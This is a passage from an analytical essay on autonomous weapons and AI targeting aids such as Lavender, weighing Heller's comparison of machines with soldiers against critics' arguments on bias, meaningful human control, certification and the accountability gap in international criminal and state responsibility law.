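Bo calls this kind of problem algorithmic bias. People choose and label the examples that software learns from, and the software does worse on whatever they leave out. Facial recognition programs, for instance, have been more accurate for men than for women, and for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. The people who build a targeting system also decide what counts as suspicious. One assumption is that someone who regularly changes phone numbers may be a combatant, but a civilian might do that too.

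Bo also objects that nobody has the figures needed for a comparison. States keep much of their data on targeting errors secret, and they have not agreed on how many errors they would tolerate from a machine. An accuracy rate also describes performance only on the test sample, and war keeps producing situations that were not in it. Schwarz and Renic argue that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. They note that developers often test on small, artificial or inappropriate datasets, and that computer vision has particular trouble recognising what people are doing, especially in bad weather or from an unfamiliar angle.

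Paddy Walker, whom Schwarz and Renic cite, warns that data only slightly different from its training data can cause a weapon to make mistakes. This matters on a battlefield, where much is camouflaged or half hidden. Schwarz and Renic accept that more data and better hardware will probably ease some of these problems, but they think others may remain.

In his 2025 reply, Heller says that the objections about data and testing apply to soldiers too. An army can't train its soldiers for every situation, and it can put a machine through far more situations because machines don't need to eat or sleep. It also doesn't need to recreate fear and exhaustion for a machine that feels neither. He adds that engineers have already reduced bias in some civilian AI systems.

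Heller's standard is relative, so a weapon only has to match soldiers in the same combat situation. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city. The burden of proof is on the state that wants to use the weapon. Heller says he will happily join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they never meet the standard.

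This is a good answer to the charge that he has blind faith in technology, but it makes Bo's point about missing figures more important. If the state has to prove that its weapon is at least as good as its soldiers, it needs to know how good its soldiers are. Heller replies that psychologists have studied this and that armies have plenty of statistics on marksmanship. In one combat simulation, a quarter of 2,000 American soldiers hit fewer than six targets in ten. But marksmanship is a different skill from recognising a civilian. Where nobody has measured how well soldiers recognise civilians under comparable conditions, Heller's own rule should count against using the weapon. The state would also be assessing its own weapon, largely with secret data.

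### The three conditions of human control

Most opponents of autonomous weapons want a person to keep "meaningful human control" over each attack. Heller takes his definition of the term from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group to which Schwarz and Renic belong. Under it, the person must know what is happening in the target area and be able to react to changes. They must also have enough time to consider the target and whether the attack is necessary and proportionate, and a quick way to call the attack off.

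Heller thinks few people could do this in battle. One reason is automation bias, also called overtrust, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Studies have found it in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals. Warning people about it does not prevent it. It also gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because people see fewer reasons to check.

People can also trust a machine too little. The Vincennes's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew ignored it and believed the aircraft was descending. In 2017 the captain of another American warship, the USS John S. McCain, distrusted a new navigation system that had been "glitchy", and the ship collided with a tanker.

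Supervising a weapon also strains a person's attention. Someone who watches a screen constantly becomes overloaded, while someone who relaxes until the weapon picks a target must then concentrate suddenly, which is when people make mistakes. Swarms of fast drones would make both problems worse. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who studied air-defence systems, conclude that the law should prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Heller replies that such a ban makes sense only if losing control leads to more unnecessary deaths, and he expects it to lead to fewer.

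Heller is convincing about how hard it is to supervise an autonomous weapon, and his evidence on overtrust is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that putting a person in front of a screen is enough. But a bad supervisor can still be better than none. The crew of the Vincennes wrongly used their power to fire, a mistake that someone who can only cancel an attack cannot make. A supervisor who trusts the weapon too little will spare some lawful targets, which may lose their own side a battle but will not usually kill civilians. The main exception is defence against incoming missiles, where failing to fire can be fatal. Critics also have a separate reason for wanting human control, which is that they want someone to blame when things go wrong.

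### Certification before the battle

Heller would replace control during the attack with what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They would normally have time, information and colleagues to consult, and they would not be under fire, so they could use Type 2 thinking. Heller accepts that they might still trust the weapon too much or too little, but he thinks the risk would be smaller.

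Time to think helps, but it does not always prevent bad decisions. In Kabul in 2021, American forces followed a white car for about eight hours before attacking it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model, and it discounted signs that this was a different car. Heller cites this case, along with research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts, as a reason to distrust soldiers. Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink largely from the blunders of senior officials, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which they had weeks to discuss. Officials who certify weapons could fail in the same way, particularly if their government has already spent billions on the weapon.

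A more basic difficulty is that the battlefield can change after certification. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy tanks in a valley over the next six hours, after checking that there are no civilians there. Two hours later, a column of refugees enters the valley and mixes with the tanks. The commander's decision was correct when it was made, but it no longer fits the facts. The First Additional Protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive. Either the weapon or a person therefore has to detect the change and stop the attack.

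Heller could answer that a cruise missile has the same problem during its flight of up to fifteen minutes, but circumstances have much longer to change when a weapon waits over a valley for six hours. A commander could reduce the risk by certifying the weapon for a small area and a short time. This would fit Heller's standard, under which a weapon may be good enough for one situation and not for another, but it would lose some of the military advantage of a weapon that can search for targets by itself.

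Heller presents certification and control as alternatives, but an army could use both. It could certify the weapon beforehand and still have someone watch for refugees, with the power to stop the attack. That supervisor would have the narrower task of checking whether the conditions for the certificate still hold, which would not satisfy critics who want a person to deliberate on every target. When the weapons are too fast or too numerous for a person to do even that, the army has to rely on the weapons to detect when they are in a situation nobody tested them for.

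### Lavender, the Gospel and machines that advise

Bo thinks comparing soldiers with machines is misleading, because armies mostly use AI to help people decide. Her main examples are Lavender and the Gospel, two decision-support systems that Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza. A person approves each attack, but Bo quotes a source in a report by *+972 Magazine* who said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender and normally spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was male. The Israeli military has said that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Schwarz and Renic give the American example of Project Maven, which let an operator approve up to eighty targets an hour, or one every forty-five seconds.

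In April 2024 Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued on Opinio Juris that the speed and scale of such systems threaten compliance with IHL. Bo suspects that these systems have even more potential for error than autonomous weapons. People supply the software's assumptions and the software then shapes people's decisions, so it becomes hard to tell whose error led to a wrongful attack.

Heller agrees that Lavender and the Gospel give "significant cause for concern", and he calls the fear of automation bias entirely reasonable. But he says that whether such systems help or harm is an empirical question. If the software identifies lawful targets more accurately than people could without it, it saves civilians. Automation bias does damage only when the recommendation is wrong, and when it is right, the danger is that a person will overrule it. Heller concludes that we want humans in the loop only if we cannot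 trust the machine.

The problem with this conclusion is that trust is rarely all or nothing. A system that is right about nine people in ten may do better than an unaided analyst, and well enough that the analyst stops checking. But the analyst is there to notice that the tenth person is a civilian, and twenty seconds is unlikely to be enough time for that. Heller is right that evidence could settle much of the question, since an army could test whether longer checks catch more mistakes. As Bo argues, that evidence would have to cover the people and the software working together, not the software alone.

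It would also have to count the attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts working without AI approve 100 attacks and get 2 percent wrong, which makes two wrongful attacks. With AI, they approve 1,000 in the same period and get 1 percent wrong, which makes ten. The error rate has halved, but five times as many attacks hit the wrong people. Heller's standard is whether a machine obeys the law as well as soldiers do in a given situation, and the AI does better on that test. His stated aim, however, is for war to cause as few civilian casualties as possible. The extra attacks might still serve that aim if they ended the war sooner or replaced cruder bombing, but a lower error rate does not show that they would.

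## Who is criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

A court can try a soldier who shoots a prisoner, but there may be nobody to try if an autonomous weapon does it. Critics call this an accountability gap, meaning that the outward act of a war crime takes place but no person is criminally responsible for it. Sparrow, whom Heller quotes, thinks it unethical to send weapons with sophisticated AI to war unless someone is responsible for what the weapons decide. Human Rights Watch expects gaps among both the people who use the weapons and their commanders.

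The worry that nobody will be responsible also applies to machines other than weapons. The international lawyer Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, traces it to Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines that learn from their surroundings. He argued that such machines will make mistakes their makers could not foresee, so society must either accept some harm for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines and their benefits.

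Heller treats the objection as a consequentialist one, that leaving war crimes unpunished makes further crimes more likely. Others, such as the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, think commanders have a moral duty to answer for their actions. Heller's version is easier to answer, because he only has to ask whether autonomous weapons would leave more wrongful killings unpunished than soldiers do.

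### Guilty minds and honest mistakes

Heller and nearly all his critics agree that a weapon cannot commit a crime. War crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, and a machine has none. But the people behind the weapon can be guilty. An operator may send it to kill villagers (intent), activate it when he is virtually certain that it will kill them (knowledge), or activate it while aware that it might (recklessness). Heller sees no gap in criminal responsibility in any of these cases, just as there is none when a soldier commits a crime with a rifle.

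The gap appears when the weapon does something nobody foresaw. Heller accepts that this will happen, but replies that soldiers also kill protected people without committing a crime. Suppose a soldier destroys a Red Cross ambulance that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. He meant to hit a tank, so he lacks the guilty mind that the crime requires. Heller adds that this holds even if the mistake was grossly negligent, for example if the soldier never looked for a red cross. But the soldier must actually believe the vehicle is a tank, and if he suspects it is an ambulance and fires anyway, he is reckless.

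Heller gives other examples. A drone operator mistakes funeral mourners for Taliban fighters. A soldier mistakes a child's stuffed animal for a grenade and shoots the child. Dozens of civilians arrive at an ammunition depot while a missile is already in the air. In each case people die, but nobody is guilty of a crime. Heller concludes that the objection has force only if machines make such errors more often than soldiers, and nobody yet has the data to tell whether they do.

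The size of the gap also depends on which law a court applies. The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies its founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute, which normally requires both intent and knowledge. Customary international law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, sometimes requires only recklessness. Gaeta gives the example of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s. For the crime of attacking civilians, it seems to have required intent for the attack itself but only recklessness as to whether the victims were civilians. The ICC requires intent on both points. It can convict someone who never meant to target civilians if the attack was disproportionate, but only in an international conflict.

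Suppose a commander knows from tests that a weapon sometimes fires at people carrying farm tools. He sends it into a valley where a farmer may be working, hoping it will not attack a farmer. If it kills one, judges following the ICTY's approach could convict the commander. The ICC probably could not, because he neither wanted the weapon to attack a farmer nor was sure that it would.

Heller's main argument treats recklessness as enough for criminal responsibility. In a footnote, he mentions the Rome Statute's stricter rule, under which awareness of a risk is usually not enough. The difference matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles. A rifleman usually has some belief about the person he is aiming at, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon often does not know whom it will attack, only that there is some risk of error.

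### The programmer who knew

Critics also point to the "many hands" behind an autonomous weapon, since each person involved could blame the others. Amoroso and his co-authors list the programmer, the commander, the people who launched or supervised the weapon, the lawyers who reviewed it, the manufacturer, the official who bought it and the politicians in charge.

Heller thinks critics exaggerate how hard it is to hold someone responsible. If someone deliberately uses a weapon to commit a crime, the order or the programming will probably leave a trace in the weapon's records. Knowledge and recklessness are harder to prove, but courts always have to infer them from circumstances. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim to be surprised. Heller even suggests that having many people involved could make accountability easier, because only one of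 them has to be guilty.

Heller gives the example of a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested its object recognition did. Heller says that a court could not convict the officer but could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so there is no gap in criminal responsibility.

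The example is weaker than it looks. The judges who tried Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander, described aiding and abetting as accessory to a crime that someone else commits (ICTY 2006). If the officer committed no crime, it is hard to see what crime the programmer aided. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who kept quiet about a flaw may not have had that purpose. The Statute would allow prosecutors to argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer. But they would again have to prove intent and knowledge, and the programmer knew only that such a mistake was possible.

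Gaeta also notes that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in view. Bo disagrees with her about programmers, arguing that they keep significant control over a weapon even while others are using it. Gaeta suggests another route to criminal responsibility through Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break the law. If that duty also bound the individuals involved, a serious failure to carry it out might be a crime. She presents this as an idea that still needs exploring.

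In Heller's example, the officer carried out the attack without a guilty mind, and the programmer had the knowledge but did not attack anyone. A soldier who shoots knowing that he cannot tell the two uniforms apart would be guilty, at least under law that accepts recklessness, because he has the knowledge and also commits the act. Dividing the act and the knowledge between two people can leave neither of them guilty. The same could happen with an ordinary missile whose maker hid a fault, but the maker of an autonomous weapon knows much more of what matters, including which people the weapon is likely to mistake for soldiers.

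### Command responsibility and the Orić case

A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or, under a negligence standard, should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or consciously ignored information that clearly indicated them. Amoroso and his co-authors object that a commander cannot punish a machine. Heller answers that the machine's operators are still the commander's subordinates, so the ordinary rules apply to them.

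Those rules require a subordinate to have committed a crime, so if a weapon kills civilians through an error for which nobody is guilty, its commander is not guilty either. Heller points out that the same is true when a soldier kills civilians by honest mistake.

When many people are involved, a prosecutor who cannot tell which subordinate was responsible may also be unable to tell which commander was in charge of him. Heller responds by citing the Orić case, in which the judges held that prosecutors need not name the perpetrators if they show that they belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. Heller would apply the rule to civilians too, so that managers at an arms company could be held responsible for what an unidentified programmer did.

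Heller's footnote attributes this ruling to the Appeals Chamber, but it comes from the trial judgment of 30 June 2006. The trial judges convicted Orić of failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb prisoners in Srebrenica. They sentenced him to two years, according to the ICTY's *Case Information Sheet*, and the Appeals Chamber found him not guilty on 3 July 2008.

The appeal judges did not overturn the rule about names, which the trial judges had based partly on earlier ICTY decisions. But in ICTY (2008), they stressed that prosecutors must establish that the guilty subordinates existed, however precisely they identify them. The trial judges had identified only one, the head of the military police, and had never decided on what basis he was criminally responsible or whether Orić knew, or had reason to know, of this man's criminal conduct. The appeal judges added that knowing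 about a crime is different from knowing about a particular person's part in it.

This makes the case less useful to Heller than he suggests. If guards beat a prisoner to death, his injuries show that somebody meant to hurt him, even if nobody knows who. But when an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the deaths alone don't show whether anyone knew of the fault. To prove that someone on the programming team had a guilty mind, a prosecutor will usually have to find out who knew what, and so will already have identified that person.

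Heller accepts only one gap in command responsibility that is specific to autonomous weapons. It arises when someone is guilty of a war crime involving the weapon, nobody can identify that person, and their group falls outside any military or civilian chain of command. He expects such cases to be exceedingly rare or even non-existent. He may be right, but a more common problem is likely to be that nobody can prove any subordinate was guilty.

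### Bo's case for changing the law

Bo accepts that war already has an accountability gap. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she argues that nobody has to accept it as permanent, because the laws, policies and assumptions behind it can change. Courts have tried few people for unlawful attacks. She attributes this partly to a legal framework aimed at intended harm, partly to governments' lack of will to deal with unintended harm, and partly to the assumption that some mistakes are inevitable.

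Bo draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears when several people prepare an attack. The analyst who estimates civilian deaths may feel the commander wanted a low figure. The commander can say he relied on the estimate. Both can blame poor intelligence for missing the civilians. She suspects that armies often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they choose targets.

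AI adds people and steps to this process. A worker who mislabels training images may cause the software to flag the wrong man, and an analyst may then approve the attack because he trusts the software. Bo wants courts to look at the whole system because it makes little sense to ask whether such an error was human or mechanical.

She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. Studies of some air accidents found that pilots, as the nearest human operators, were still held responsible even as automation took over more of the flying. Something similar has happened after accidents with self-driving cars. An army could appear to close the responsibility gap by always blaming the commander, even if he had little control over what went wrong.

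Bo thinks three parts of criminal law may need rethinking. The first is the act, since it may be unclear who launches an attack when software selects the target. Gaeta answers that the user who employs the weapon in an attack performs the act, even if the weapon hits something the user did not intend to hit. The second is the guilty mind, where Bo expects courts to rely less on direct intent and more on whether people could foresee and understand the risks. The third is causation, which may be the hardest because a programmer's choice can come years before a death, and it may be impossible to reconstruct why the software did what it did.

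Bo expects prosecutors to focus increasingly on people who failed to stop an attack. This approach fits badly with Heller's proposal to replace human control with certification, because someone without the power to stop an attack cannot be guilty of failing to stop it. Gaeta and Bo say in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on responsibility for autonomous weapons that applying this approach as widely as possible requires people who can supervise, intervene and stop the weapon.

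Bo is right that the present gap is partly a choice. Ordinary criminal law often punishes people who cause deaths they did not intend. Gaeta mentions a Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. A court convicted him because he was still supposed to be watching the road. But Bo raises more questions about how to change the law of war crimes than she answers. When she wrote, no court had tried a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

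She also does not refute Heller's comparison directly. A law against reckless attacks would cover soldiers as well as the users of autonomous weapons, so the need for such a law is not a reason to ban the weapons. Her claim that AI makes responsibility harder to trace is a stronger objection to his argument, and his own example of the programmer supports it. Heller does not return to accountability in his 2025 reply.

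### Whether a state should answer for more than a soldier

Heller treats a soldier's mistake and a machine's mistake as equivalent if the law punishes neither. But there are good reasons to excuse the soldier. He may have two seconds to decide, he may be exhausted and afraid, and the threat of prison will not help him see more clearly. These reasons do not apply to the officials who choose and certify a weapon. Heller trusts them more than soldiers because they can take their time, and for the same reason the law could expect more of them. An official who approves a weapon without checking whether it can recognise an ambulance is harder to excuse than a frightened soldier who makes a mistake.

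States could criminalise gross negligence in approving a weapon. International criminal law already uses a similar standard for commanders, and the trial judges in the ICTY's Orić case described command responsibility as covering a lack of due diligence in supervision. But command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, so states would probably have to create a new offence for officials who approve a weapon that kills people when no one else is guilty.

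Heller could object that stricter rules for machines would push armies back towards soldiers, who might kill more civilians. That is a good argument against punishing officials for every error a weapon makes, but a poor one against punishing gross negligence, which officials can avoid by testing the weapon properly. Some gap in criminal responsibility would remain, because a careful official would be innocent if the weapon failed in a way no reasonable test could have revealed.

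A software error can also spread further than a soldier's mistake. Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who warns that a flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so a whole fleet could attack the wrong targets. An army that finds the flaw can withdraw the fleet or correct the software, whereas it cannot correct its soldiers' fear in the same way. But the first failure could kill many people before anyone finds the flaw, and Heller's comparison of error rates would have to account for that.

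A state can also be responsible without any individual being guilty. If its forces break IHL, it owes reparation to those it has wronged. Gaeta considers it beyond question that when a state's armed forces use an autonomous weapon, what the weapon does counts as the state's act, including attacks that nobody intended. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, likewise argues that these weapons raise no new problem for the law of state responsibility, because a commander still has to authorise their use. She suggests treating a future weapon able to rewrite its own rules of operation as an agent of the state, much like a state organ.

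The harder question is whether a mistaken attack violates IHL at all. Pacholska imagines a military base guarded by an automatic gun system. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to the warning lights and sounds. In one version, sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander approves the attack. In another, the system fires by itself. Civilians are the object of the attack in both versions, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction.

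Pacholska finds modest support in past cases for the view that a state is not responsible when its forces kill civilians through a reasonable mistake. Abhimanyu Jain reaches the same conclusion from state practice. Gaeta and Bo are not convinced, because the ban on attacking civilians contains no exception for mistakes, and the law of state responsibility does not list error among its general excuses. On their view, a state would owe reparation for civilian deaths even if everyone involved had acted carefully. If Jain is right, the accountability gap can extend to the state as well.

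Even on Jain's view, the mistake has to be reasonable, and a state that had months to test a weapon has less excuse than a sentry with a few seconds to decide. The state would also have to explain what it did with that time. Heller puts the burden of proof on the state and adds that it must not leave the legal review of new weapons to their manufacturers. These requirements could help determine whether a mistake was reasonable, but holding the state responsible would still be difficult. Victims usually depend on their own government to bring a claim, and international courts can generally hear one only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction. States often pay compensation without admitting that they broke the law.
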